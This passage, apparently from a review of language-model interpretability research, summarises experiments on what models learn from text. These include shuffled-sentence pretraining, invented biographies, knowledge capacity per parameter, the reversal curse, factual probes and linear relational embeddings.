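Researchers can test what models learn from text beyond which pairs of words co-occur by altering the text, training a new model on it and comparing that model with one trained on the original. If nothing else differs, any difference between the models was caused by the alteration. This gives more direct evidence about learning than any measurement on a single trained model, but each altered text requires its own training run. Most of these experiments therefore use small models, and many use invented languages or invented people.

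### Shuffled sentences

Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, tested how much a model can learn just from which words share a sentence. They used RoBERTa, a masked language model from 2019 with 125 million parameters. Such models learn by filling in hidden words from the text on both sides. The normal training text was 16 gigabytes of books and Wikipedia. In a second version, the researchers moved every word to a new position within its sentence, which destroyed the grammar but kept the co-occurrences. In a third, they drew words at random according to their frequency, which destroyed the co-occurrences as well.

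They then fine-tuned each model, training it further on labelled examples of a particular task with normal word order. The last row of the table gives the results of a test without fine-tuning.

| Test (accuracy in %) | Normal text | Shuffled sentences | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this sentence answer the question? (QNLI) | 92.5 | 89.1 | 66.9 |
| Does one sentence follow from the other? (MNLI) | 86.1 | 82.6 | 71.9 |
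| Do two sentences with much the same words mean the same? (PAWS) | 94.5 | 89.7 | 58.6 |
| Singular or plural verb? (no fine-tuning) | 91.2 | 59.0 | 65.4 |

Shuffling lowered scores by an average of 3.3 points on the fine-tuned tasks scored by accuracy, while random words lowered them by 18. Sinha and colleagues concluded that co-occurrence statistics explain most of what this kind of pretraining contributes. But on the verb test, whose sentences put another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "the keys to the cabinet", the shuffled model scored little better than the 50% expected from guessing. On a second set of agreement sentences, which substituted random words for the original ones, the shuffled model did not trail the normally trained model in this way, although scores varied widely between training runs.

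Fine-tuning explains much of the contrast. When the researchers also shuffled the labelled examples used for fine-tuning, accuracy fell noticeably on most tasks. The models had evidently learned what they needed about word order from those examples.

The shuffled text also retained more information about word order than it seemed to. In *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) pointed out that Sinha and colleagues had shuffled whole words before RoBERTa's software split the rarer ones into fragments. The fragments of a long word therefore stayed in order, and the model could learn from them what it means for two positions to be adjacent. In short sentences, shuffling often left some original neighbours together by chance. The words themselves also provide clues about the original sentence, because a word such as "thank" is typical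 of short, formulaic sentences.

Ravishankar and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each model's hidden states to tell which of two words came first in a normal sentence. It was right 82% of the time with the normal model, 66% with the shuffled one and 50% with a model given no information about word positions. They also tested harder tasks, with sentences such as "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him". Both names fit the surrounding words equally well, so a reader needs to know who did the explaining. On a group of such context-sensitive tasks, shuffling lowered scores by 8.1 points on average. The 3.3-point figure therefore understates what word order contributes, since it comes from lenient tests and text that still had some order in it. Even so, a model can learn a surprising amount about word meaning from scrambled sentences.

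### A language of synonyms

In *The Distributional Hypothesis Does Not Fully Explain the Benefits of Masked Language Model Pretraining*, Chiang and Yogatama (2023) tested the similarity claim in an invented language. Each meaning in the language has two synonyms, an a-word and a b-word, like "tasty" and "delicious" in English. Two random processes generate sequences of meanings, and they differ in which meanings tend to follow which. In one training text, either synonym could express a meaning at any time, so both had the same contexts. In the other, the first process always used a-words and the second always used b-words, so synonyms had different contexts.

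Chiang and Yogatama trained one small transformer on each text and fine-tuned both on a task that depends only on meanings. The models had to recognise sequences that contain a meaning from one set, followed at some point by one from a second set and later by one from a third. Half the examples used a-words from the first process, and half b-words from the second. The model whose synonyms had shared contexts needed fewer examples, because what it learned from a-words also applied to b-words.

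The researchers then fine-tuned the models only on a-words and tested them on b-words. The model trained without shared contexts failed completely. The other model succeeded at first, but its advantage faded with more fine-tuning, unless a tenth of the fine-tuning examples used b-words.

A further test kept the a-words but took the sequences from the other process. Both pretrained models did better than a model without pretraining, and shared contexts gave no additional advantage. The benefit of pretraining in this test therefore did not depend on synonyms having similar contexts. Randomly rearranging the trained weights within each module removed nearly all of the benefit, so it did not come just from the range of weight values.

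Chiang and Yogatama found a similar gap in BERT, Google's masked language model from 2018. If similar contexts explained how well BERT generalizes, the expressions it treated as equivalent before fine-tuning should be the ones it treated as synonyms afterwards. They found no such relationship on tests of sentiment and inference. Their version of the hypothesis covers only synonyms, so the result limits the claim about similar contexts but leaves open whether other patterns in the text explain the rest of BERT's generalization.

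### Learning a construction without examples

English speakers usually say "five beautiful days". They can also say "a beautiful five days", with a singular article before a plural noun, but not "a five beautiful days". Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, tested whether a model needs examples of this construction to learn it. Their training text had 100 million words, roughly as many as a person encounters while growing up. They found 2,448 examples of the construction, in about 0.02% of the text's utterances.

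They trained small transformers with and without these examples. In the test, a model had to rate a correct phrase above four corrupted versions, one with the adjective and number swapped and three with a word missing. Random guessing would get all four comparisons right 6.25% of the time. Models trained with the examples scored about 70%, and those trained without them scored 47%. Models that only count sequences of two or four words scored 0%.

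Misra and Mahowald also replaced the examples with an ungrammatical order, "ninety whopping a pages". Models trained on this text scored 37% on the order they had seen. Other models scored higher on the real construction without having seen it, so something else in the English they were trained on must have helped them learn it.

To find out what, they also removed related phrases such as "a few days" and "five miles is a long way to go", in which a plural amount behaves like a singular. The models then gave the construction a much lower probability. Removing at least as much random text had less effect. The models had also learned a shallower pattern, that adjectives follow "a" or "an" about 15 times as often as numbers do. Making the two equally common there also lowered the construction's probability. Removing phrases such as "the beautiful five days" made almost no difference, although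 they look the most closely related to the construction.

The remaining text made up for much of what was missing, as happened with the months whose links Karkada and colleagues erased from their table. The examples still helped, particularly when they contained many different adjectives and nouns.

### Invented people

If an arbitrary fact is missing from the training text, a model cannot infer it from related text. To study such facts, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and city of work. A program chose everything at random except the city of work, which was determined by the employer. It then wrote a six-sentence biography of each person, choosing from about 50 templates for each sentence. One biography begins, "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996."

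They trained a GPT-2-style model from scratch on all the biographies, fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half the people, and then asked it about the other half. With one biography per person, the model predicted the first token of each detail in the biographies with over 99% accuracy but answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. It did best on birth dates, at 33%, because they always came directly after the name. A larger model and 1,350 passes through the text did not solve the problem.

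Five biographies per person, with the same facts in different wording and sentence order, raised the score to 96.6%. New wording without reordering gave 41%, and five orderings of the same sentences gave 70%.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained probes on the models' hidden states. In the model trained on one biography per person, a probe could hardly predict the employer until the token just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped from about 2% to nearly 100%. The model had linked the employer to the whole preceding passage, including the person's birth date, birth city, university and field of study. A question that contains only the person's name does not supply that passage. In the model trained on five varied biographies per person, probes could predict nearly all six details before any of them had appeared in the text, because the changing order of the details left the name as the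 only reliable cue.

This complicates the learnability claim, because a text can contain enough information for a model to recite a fact without training it to answer a question about that fact. The result of a search for where a fact is stored may also depend on how the training text presented the fact, even when two models have the same design and were trained on text about the same people.

A model can learn to recall some facts without seeing each one paraphrased. When Allen-Zhu and Li gave some people varied biographies, the model also became better at answering questions about people who had only one. Mixing questions and answers about half of the people into the original training had a similar effect, raising accuracy for the other half to 86.6% even when each person had a single biography. The model can apparently learn from some people how to connect details to a name and then do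 so for others, but it still has to read each person's details in some form.

### How many facts fit in a model

Because the details are random, it is possible to calculate how much information they contain. Choosing one of n equally likely values takes log₂ n bits. Each person has one of 67,200 birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 subjects, 263 employers and 2 pronouns:

16.04 + 7.64 + 8.23 + 6.64 + 8.04 + 1.00 = 47.59 bits

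The city where a person works adds no information, because the employer determines it. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), which uses the same kind of data, reports a total of about 47.6 bits.

In a later part of the *Physics of Language Models* series, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) divided the amount of information that models had learned by their number of parameters. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit after 100 exposures. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 100 million parameters can store 200 million bits, or the details of about 4.2 million people, excluding their names. This is an average of 24 parameters per person across the whole model, and it does not mean that 24 particular weights hold the facts about Anya Forger.

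In the same experiments, transformers without feed-forward layers also stored close to 2 bits of knowledge per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times. So a transformer can store facts without the layers thought to hold them. An ordinary transformer, with feed-forward layers, may still store most of its facts in them.

How much useful information a model stores also depends on the other text in its training data. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, models stored about one-twentieth as much useful information after 100 exposures as they did without the junk. Putting a special token in front of every useful passage raised this to half as much. Including the site's name in the training text gives web pages a comparable marker.

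Later estimates vary with the material being memorized. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained GPT-style models on random strings, which contain no patterns, and measured how much the trained models helped to compress those strings. They found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter for small transformers that had to memorize random labels. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) notes that the earlier figures of 2 and 3.6 bits each apply to a particular dataset size. It measures the width a transformer needs to memorize every item perfectly, and finds that this width grows with the logarithm of the number of items.

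Allen-Zhu and Li estimated that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold all the knowledge in the English Wikipedia and English textbooks. Lu and colleagues estimated in 2024, in work cited by *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), that memorizing every fact in the database Wikidata would take about 1,000 billion parameters and 100 passes through the data. The two estimates cover different collections of facts and assume different amounts of training, so neither gives a general ratio of parameters to facts.

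### Facts that work in one direction

Varied wording does not help a model recall a fact in reverse order if every version puts the same thing first. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases, all with the description before the name. The largest GPT-3 model produced the right name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the right description from the name only 0.1% of the time. For facts that put the name first, the scores were 50.0% in the trained order and 0.0% in reverse, where the correct name was no more probable than a random one.

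PMI does not predict this failure. Its formula is symmetric in i and j, so "Hawthorne" and "Abyssal Melodies" have a single PMI value, and every sentence that mentions both raises it. If a model learned facts by copying the PMI table, it would recall the composer from the title as easily as the title from the composer. Word2vec comes close to this, because its window extends in both directions and each word is used as the centre word in turn.

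Next-token prediction is asymmetric because a model predicts each token only from the tokens before it. Training on "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne" makes the name more probable after the title. The model predicts the title only from "The composer of", so nothing in this update makes the title more probable after the name. The failure to recall the title from the name counts against symmetric co-occurrence as an account of how these models learn facts. It does not refute Harris, whose definition of an environment includes the position of each element.

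Zhang and Willits (2024), in *Distributional Language Models and the Representation of Multiple Kinds of Semantic Relations*, found a similar result on a small scale. They trained simple recurrent networks, the type Elman used, on an artificial language of three-word sentences like "dogs can eat" and "trucks can park", in which animal words and vehicle words predicted different groups of verbs. The networks learned to predict the right group, but their input weights for the two groups remained very similar, as if "eat" and "park" were interchangeable. The verbs differed in which words came before them, but that difference didn't help the networks predict what came after.

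In a test about real people, Berglund and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It named a parent 79% of the time. When they gave it a parent it had named and asked for the child, it succeeded 33% of the time. For example, it answered that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer but failed to name her son. This is weaker evidence than the fine-tuning test, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often the two names appeared in each order in the training text. GPT-4's training might also have discouraged it from answering questions about private individuals, although Llama models without such training showed the same pattern.

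Changing the training method can largely prevent the reversal curse. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, a model that learns by filling gaps in a text. On one reversal task, GLM scored about 80% and Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text twice, once normally and once with the words in reverse order but names kept intact. These models did far better on reversed questions than standard models trained with the same amount of computation. Golovneva and colleagues also explained that more text is not enough because most facts are rare, so even the whole internet may state many of them in only one direction.

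### Learning in stages

Zucchet and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained models on invented biographies. The models first learned which answers were possible, such as the names of the universities. Performance then plateaued before they learned which university each person had attended. With 300 equally common universities, a model on this plateau can only give each one a probability of 1/300, for a loss of 5.7. During the plateau, the models formed the attention circuits they later used to recall facts about individuals.

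The plateau was shorter when some people appeared much more often than others. Confident wrong answers about unknown people emerged at the same time as correct answers about known ones. Fine-tuning the model on new people was difficult because it quickly damaged the facts already in the model. The order of the stages resembles the one in the theory of word vectors, where the patterns that many words share are learned first. However, the model here also has to develop a way of using the person's name before it can learn individual facts.

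### How true statements keep company

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that true statements in text tend to appear with other true statements, and false ones with other false ones. For example, a writer who calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to claim that the Earth is flat. A model can therefore predict text better if it keeps track of whether the statements so far have been true.

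They looked for this pattern in news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event was real. About 2.1% of the events were marked as certainly false. If these were distributed independently, two events from the same article would both be false 0.044% of the time. The actual rate was about 0.09%, roughly twice as high, which corresponds to a PMI (see the previous section) of about 0.7. The test is indirect because a true statement can mention an event that didn't happen, as in an accurate report that a meeting did not take place.

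In one experiment, researchers trained a one-layer transformer without a feed-forward layer on sequences of two statements. Each statement paired a subject with an attribute, such as France's capital with Paris, and the two attributes in a sequence were either both correct or both random. Training had two phases, even when 99% of the sequences were true. Within about 1,000 batches of examples, the model had memorized the correct attributes, and it predicted them confidently even after a false first statement. After about 7,500 batches, its hidden states began to separate true first statements from false ones along a single direction, and the model became less confident after a false one.

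Ravfogel and colleagues worked out the mechanism in an even simpler version. The model retrieves the attribute it has memorized for the first subject and, in effect, subtracts the attribute it has just read. If the two match, they largely cancel and leave a shorter vector. A later step, layer normalization, rescales every vector to the same length, which enlarges what remains and makes the next prediction more confident. If the two don't match, they don't cancel and the prediction is less certain.

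In this model, "true" means matching the attribute that appears most often with the subject. If most of the training text repeated a myth, the same mechanism would classify the myth as true and its correction as false. Such a direction also depends on facts the model has already memorized, so it could not show whether an unfamiliar statement is true.

### Wings and passengers

Frequency can mislead a model in a subtler way. Planes have both wings and passengers, but only having wings is part of what makes something a plane. Psychologists call properties like having wings principled and properties like having passengers statistical. Some have argued that people cannot learn the difference from associations, because "planes have wings" and "planes have passengers" have the same form.

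Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2026), in *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction from the Statistics of Language*, tested this with 208 such statements, which 84 people rated from −3 (completely false) to 3 (completely true). "Airplanes have wings" scored 2.9, and 2.6 when "because they are airplanes" was added. The same addition lowered the score for "Airplanes have passengers" from 1.8 to 0.6. The participants also rated how common each property is, because principled properties tend to be more common and the researchers wanted to account for that.

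Hu and colleagues tested six models from 2018 and 2019, including BERT and GPT-2, by measuring how similar the vector for "airplanes" was to the vector for "have wings" or "have passengers". Principled properties scored higher, but the difference largely disappeared once the researchers accounted for how common each property was. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could answer the questions directly. GPT-4's ratings clearly distinguished principled properties from the others, while GPT-3.5's did so only weakly. On the study's items, GPT-4's judgements had a correlation of 0.61 with people's, compared with 0.21 to 0.28 for the older models.

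Hu and colleagues take GPT-4's success as proof that language alone can teach the distinction, but the comparison is too weak to prove this. Besides being larger than the six older models, GPT-4 was trained on different data, trained further to answer questions, and given a different test. Some of its training text may also have discussed the distinction itself. The result does show that a failure in BERT-sized models is poor evidence that something is unlearnable, and the same caution applies to other negative results from that period.

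### What grammar and single facts need

Evidence for a grammatical pattern is spread across much of the language. When Misra and Mahowald removed every phrase they could find like "a beautiful five days" from the training text, other phrases still showed that an amount can behave like a singular noun. Nothing else in the text is evidence for a randomly chosen birth date, so if the text never states Anya Forger's, a model can't do better than a one-in-67,200 guess. Most real facts are somewhere in between. A person's name and native language, for example, are some evidence of where they were born.

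Repetition and variety affect the learning of grammar and facts differently. Models could learn the construction from 0.02% of the utterances, partly because each example reinforced patterns they had already learned from other text. They needed hundreds of exposures to an invented fact before they stored it efficiently, and the sentences had to link the fact to the person's name rather than to a fixed passage. Variety helps models learn which words can fill a position in a grammatical construction and which words in a sentence can change without changing the fact it states.

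Order affects how well a model learns both grammar and facts. Shuffling the words in sentences preserves many associations between words but removes most of the evidence for verb agreement, and a model that sees a fact stated in only one order may be unable to retrieve it in the other. Both grammar and facts can therefore be learned from text, but under different conditions. A model can learn grammar from text that never shows the exact pattern, but it can learn an arbitrary fact only if the text states it, preferably many times and in the order in which someone will later ask about it.

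### From small models to large ones

There is some evidence that small models learn in the same way as larger ones. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined more than 1,400 training snapshots of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. In all the models, predictions first followed the frequencies of single words, then of pairs, then of longer sequences. Frequency, short word sequences and similarity to the context together explained up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities the models gave words.

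This supports using small models to study how prediction develops in general. It is much weaker evidence about how models learn facts, because the test sentences contained no capitalized words after the first, and so almost no names of people or places. The larger models' predictions also moved further from the frequencies of short sequences, so they could have abilities that small models lack.

A different limitation of invented biographies is that their facts are independent, easy to state in one sentence and, in most of the experiments, equally common. Real facts overlap, change over time and differ enormously in how often people write about them, so we cannot use a capacity in bits per parameter to predict which facts a large model will know. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) therefore models factual recall as a function of both model size and topic frequency.

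Large models can also answer in ways that these experiments exclude. Berglund and colleagues found that models easily reverse a fact when it is in the prompt. A model that reasons in writing before it answers could list possible children of Mary Lee Pfeiffer, recall each one's mother and find the match, without having stored the reverse fact. Its correct answer would then be weak evidence of how its weights represent the relation.

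For most commercial models, outside researchers do not know how often the training text stated a fact, in which words, or in which direction. They also cannot retrain these models on altered text, so they have to look for the fact in the trained network.

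## What probes and corpus counts show about words and facts

Researchers who cannot retrain a model can examine its vectors, ask it questions and, if the training text is public, count how often that text mentions a fact. Static embeddings are the easiest vectors to start with, and researchers were extracting facts from similar vectors years before the first transformer.

### Maps and populations from newspapers

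Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, recovered a rough map of the United States from newspaper text. They took samples of 3 to 5 million words from the *Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Times* and the *Los Angeles Times*, and used latent semantic analysis to give each word a vector of 300 numbers. They then arranged 50 large cities on a plane so that cities with similar vectors were close together. This arrangement's correlation with the real map (1 would be a perfect match) was 0.53 for the *Wall Street Journal*, 0.43 for the *Los Angeles Times* and 0.28 for the *New York Times*.

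Newspaper stories often open with the name of a city and its state, which could explain the result, so Louwerse and Zwaan also counted how often the city names occurred within five words of each other in a trillion words of web text. These raw counts gave a correlation of 0.32. Population was easier to recover. The number of times a newspaper mentioned a city correlated with its population at between 0.61 and 0.85. When 28 students in Memphis guessed the populations, their guesses correlated more strongly with the newspapers' mentions (0.67 to 0.69) than with the true figures (0.51).

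Turning Louwerse and Zwaan's map upside down leaves every distance the same, so they could not tell from the text which side was north. *Spatial representations without spatial computations* (2022) makes the same point about this early work, while arguing that a map can form without any memory system dedicated to space. A probe trained on real coordinates, like the ones Gurnee and Tegmark used on Llama-2, avoids the problem only because the coordinates in its training examples already specify which way is north.

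Direct co-occurrence seems to matter more for cities than for months. *Reconstructing Maps from Text* describes an experiment that controlled which city names occurred together. Traditional distributional models could reproduce the map only when the names co-occurred, but a model that stores individual instances could reproduce it even when they did not. The circle of months still appeared in a similar test by Karkada and colleagues. This may be because the use of more words varies with the seasons than varies smoothly from city to city, but the two experiments also used different methods.

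### What a cluster of names contains

In *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes* (2015), Gupta and colleagues trained a regression model to predict facts of the kind found in a database, such as Italy's population, from the word vectors of countries and cities. The facts included both numbers and categories, and the model's error was 30% lower than the baseline's. The vectors therefore contain real information about the world, but a regression can do fairly well by giving similar countries similar values. It would have more trouble with a value that can't be guessed from a country's neighbours and trading partners.

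Grindrod and Grindrod (2025), in *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, used k-means to sort all 50,265 of RoBERTa's static embeddings, each a vector of 768 numbers, into 200 clusters. K-means assigns each vector to the nearest of 200 centres, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats. After reading through the clusters, they set aside 74, mostly of symbols, word fragments or variants of a single word, and listed 67 as the clearest examples of shared meaning. One contains "smell", "scent" and "aroma", and others contain family members, time zones, sports teams and Halloween figures.

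Grindrod and Grindrod were testing meaning eliminativism, the philosophical term for views like Elman's, which have no store of word meanings. If RoBERTa worked that way, its static embeddings could be mere placeholders, but the clusters are good evidence that they are not. The words were sorted automatically, but two people read the clusters and labelled them. In a second study, Grindrod and Grindrod compared the clusters with people's ratings of words, such as how pleasant or concrete they are. They describe the overall findings as very positive.

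The clusters mix lexical knowledge, about what words mean, with encyclopedic knowledge, about the world. The words nearest the centre of one cluster are "Trump", "Obama", "Putin", "Tillerson" and "Clinton". Grindrod and Grindrod remark that a fact about the world arguably unites these names, because being a politician is not part of what "Putin" means. Another cluster, produced by the same training and sorting procedure, contains "incredible", "fantastic" and "amazing", and does seem to reflect the meanings of its words.

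This blurring supports the shared-storage claim for one kind of fact, namely what sort of thing a name refers to. Putin's membership of the cluster does not show which country he leads. Even the categories are not always reliable, since one of the five most central words in the cluster labelled "Cities" is "California". The clusters group names that people write about in similar ways, as the similarity claim predicts, but they contain much less information than a table of facts. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, notes that a transformer's layers then add information about the surrounding text and the world.

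### The trouble with synonyms

*Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) reports that synonymy is one of the hardest relations to find in the vectors a model learns from text. Harris's claim that words with nearly identical environments are synonyms implies that it should be the easiest.

They took nouns from sentences in which annotators had marked the sense of each word, and used WordNet to identify how the nouns were related. For a pair of nouns with vectors w and v, their probe calculates a score wᵀWᵣv for each relation r, using a matrix Wᵣ learned in training, and chooses the relation with the highest score. The two nouns always came from different sentences, and no word appeared in both the training and test data. Such overlap can raise a probe's accuracy. In a 2020 test of BERT that Cao and colleagues describe, a probe for category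 relations was over 90% accurate when one word of the pair had appeared in its training data, and under 60% accurate when neither had.

The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of pairs labeled as synonyms that really are synonyms with the share of real synonyms that the probe finds. A perfect F1 score is 1. Cao and colleagues also trained probes on random vectors and subtracted their scores, so 0 means that the model's vectors did no better than random ones.

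| How the second noun relates to the first | fastText (static) | ModernBERT | LLaDA | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More general (robin, bird) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| More specific (bird, robin) | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Whole (leg, body) | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Part (body, leg) | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Synonym | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Antonym | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
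| Unrelated | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.46 |

ModernBERT is a masked language model, Llama 3.1 predicts the next token, and LLaDA is a diffusion model, which fills in masked text over several steps. All the scores for real relations are low, and Llama 3.1 does no better on synonyms than fastText, a word2vec-style model with one vector per word. Context can even make a word's vector a worse guide to its meaning. Cao and colleagues describe an experiment from 2021 with sentences such as "we're going to the airport by coach". Replacing "coach" with "bus" should change BERT's vector for the word less than replacing it with "bicycle". It did so in fewer than half of the cases, while static vectors passed in more than half.

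The probe's failure to pick out synonyms is evidence against Harris's rule that near-identical distribution means synonymy, at least as these models represent distribution. If Wᵣ is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged, the probe's score is the dot product of the two vectors, a simple measure of their closeness. The probe could therefore have learned to pick out synonyms if they were reliably the closest pairs. The result is weaker evidence against the looser claim that similar contexts go with similar meanings, because the probe had to distinguish synonyms from other closely related words, which also have similar contexts, and it was much better at recognizing unrelated pairs. Cao and colleagues also excluded easy pairs such as "bird" and "birds", and they used only linear probes, which could miss a more complicated pattern.

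### Filling in the blank

Researchers can test a model's factual knowledge without reading its vectors, by prompting it to complete a factual sentence. The best-known early test is LAMA (short for "language model analysis"), which Petroni and colleagues introduced in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019). They turned facts into sentences with a missing word, such as "Dante was born in ___", and checked how highly a model ranked the right word among a fixed list of candidates. The facts came from several sources, including T-REx, which supplied 41 Wikidata relations, and Google-RE, which supplied three relations about births and deaths.

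The results surprised many people at the time because BERT-large did about as well as systems built to extract facts from text. *CoLAKE* (2020) reports a later comparison in which models chose from about 18,000 candidate words. A smaller BERT ranked the right word first for 32.5% of the T-REx facts and 11.4% of the Google-RE facts, while RoBERTa scored 24.7% and 5.3%.

But a model can fill in some of these blanks without knowing the fact. An Italian-sounding name is a good clue that someone speaks Italian, and a product's name often includes its maker's. Pörner and colleagues made a harder version of the test, LAMA-UHN, by filtering out facts that were easy to guess. The filter changes the gaps between models as well as their scores. CoLAKE, a model trained on text together with a database of facts, scored 2.5 percentage points higher than a larger model on Google-RE, but only 1.2 points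 higher on the filtered version.

A model may also fail to recall a fact when the question is worded one way and succeed when it is worded another. *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) explains that a LAMA score is therefore only a lower bound on what the model knows, and that researchers raised BERT's scores considerably by trying a variety of prompts. Researchers also raised the scores by supplying a relevant passage, but this tests reading more than parametric knowledge.

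*Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) describes two more tests. The first adds a negation to each sentence, which should change the answer. The second puts a misleading word before the sentence, as in "Talk? Birds can ___", and uses only questions that BERT-large had answered correctly without that word. The paper's subtitle, *Birds Can Talk, But Cannot Fly*, illustrates the errors these tests can reveal. A model that gives the same answer with and without "not" has learned that the words "birds" and "fly" occur together, rather than the fact that birds can fly.

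These tests date from when models were small and could fill in only one word. Current models answer such questions easily, but the confounds remain. For instance, clues in names also affect the earlier section's probes for places in New York City.

### Rare facts

When a model's training text is public, researchers can compare the model's answers with that text. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal and colleagues used software that identifies the people, places and things named in a document. For each question in several quizzes, they counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of the question and its answer. Models, including one with 176 billion parameters, were more accurate on questions with more of these documents. Kandpal and colleagues report both correlational and causal evidence for this relationship.

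Larger models did better on rare facts, but Kandpal and colleagues estimated that the models of 2022 would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to be competitive on questions about such facts. Letting a model look up documents made it less dependent on how often a fact appeared in its training data. Mallen and colleagues also linked frequency to factual recall in 2023.

These counts predict accuracy even though they do not measure whether a document states the fact. This correlation fits the experiments with invented people, in which models needed many exposures to store a fact efficiently. The correlation does not show how a model represents a frequent fact internally or whether it represents a rare one differently.

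### One linear map for a whole relation

The most detailed work on that question uses linear relational embeddings (LREs). *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) uses the example "Miles Davis plays the", which a good model completes with "trumpet". Let s be the hidden state at the last token of "Miles Davis" in a middle layer, and let o be the final hidden state, from which the model predicts the next token. An LRE replaces the many layers of non-linear calculation between s and o with one matrix and one constant vector.

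The method is easiest to follow if s and o are single numbers. Suppose that the model turns s = 2 into o = 5 and that, near this point, a tiny increase in s raises o by 1.5 times as much. The best straight-line approximation is then

o ≈ 5 + 1.5 × (s − 2) = 1.5s + 2

For another subject with s = 3, it predicts 6.5. In a real model, s and o each contain thousands of numbers. The slope becomes a matrix W, called the Jacobian, which records how much each number in o responds to a small change in each number in s, and the 2 becomes a vector b. Hernandez and colleagues calculated W and b for eight subjects of the same relation and averaged them. This average understates how much the output changes from one subject to the next, so they multiplied W by a constant β greater than 1:

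LRE(s) = βWs + b

They scored each LRE in two ways. Faithfulness is how often, for new subjects, the LRE's top prediction matches the model's own. Causality is how often a change to s, calculated by running the LRE in reverse, makes the model give the intended answer. For example, to make the model say that Miles Davis plays the guitar, they took the final hidden state o′ from a sentence about the guitarist Cat Stevens, used an approximate inverse of W to calculate the change W⁻¹(o′ − o), and added it to s while the model ran. Both scores check only the first token of the answer.

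The dataset has 47 relations and more than 10,000 facts, and the tests used only facts that the model got right. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, faithfulness was above 60% for almost half of the relations. The method worked much less well when applied to the static embedding of the subject's last token, so the early layers must add information about the subject. Adding a constant vector to the subject's representation, as in word2vec's analogies, also did worse, so the arithmetic that takes "France" to "Paris" is too simple to describe how GPT-J gets from a subject to an object.

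The names of companies' chief executives are a hard case for LREs, as they are for the theory of word vectors. GPT-J could name some chief executives, but no linear map reproduced its answers well. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for OLMo 3 7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. Faithfulness was 5% for chief executives and 7% for people's mothers and fathers, compared with 88% for capitals. Two of the highest scores, 97% each, were for relations between a first name and a likely birthplace or religion, which are associations that LAMA-UHN was designed to exclude.

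The hidden state may contain the information even when the LRE is poor. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) trained linear probes on many more examples per relation and tested them on new subjects. The task was to identify the object's output vector among all those in the vocabulary. The probes' average score was 0.69 for facts about people and 0.44 for films, on a scale where always ranking the right object first gives 1 and always ranking it second gives 0.5. Results were considerably weaker for the static embeddings than for the middle and late layers.

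*Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) found that linear maps also approximate relations between forms of a word, and that the maps work nearly as well without the constant b. So a model can use the same kind of map for word forms and for facts, though not necessarily with the same weights.

### Counting subjects and objects together

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, investigated why some relations have good LREs and others do not. They used 25 factual relations from Hernandez and colleagues' dataset, but left one out of the analysis because 74% of its answers were "Antarctica". They studied GPT-J and two earlier OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The OLMo developers publish the training text and the order in which it was used in training, so Merullo and colleagues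 could search about 2 trillion tokens for about 10,000 names and count how often each subject and object had appeared in the same training sequence by any given point in training.

The average co-occurrence of a relation's subjects and objects correlated with the causality score of its LRE at 0.82, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subjects alone and 0.59 for that of the objects alone. Merullo and colleagues considered a causality score above 0.9 nearly perfect. Average scores passed that level at about 1,000 co-occurrences in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in OLMo-1B. The timing of the co-occurrences made little difference. Relations with frequent pairs already had good LREs after 41 billion tokens, about 2% of the training.

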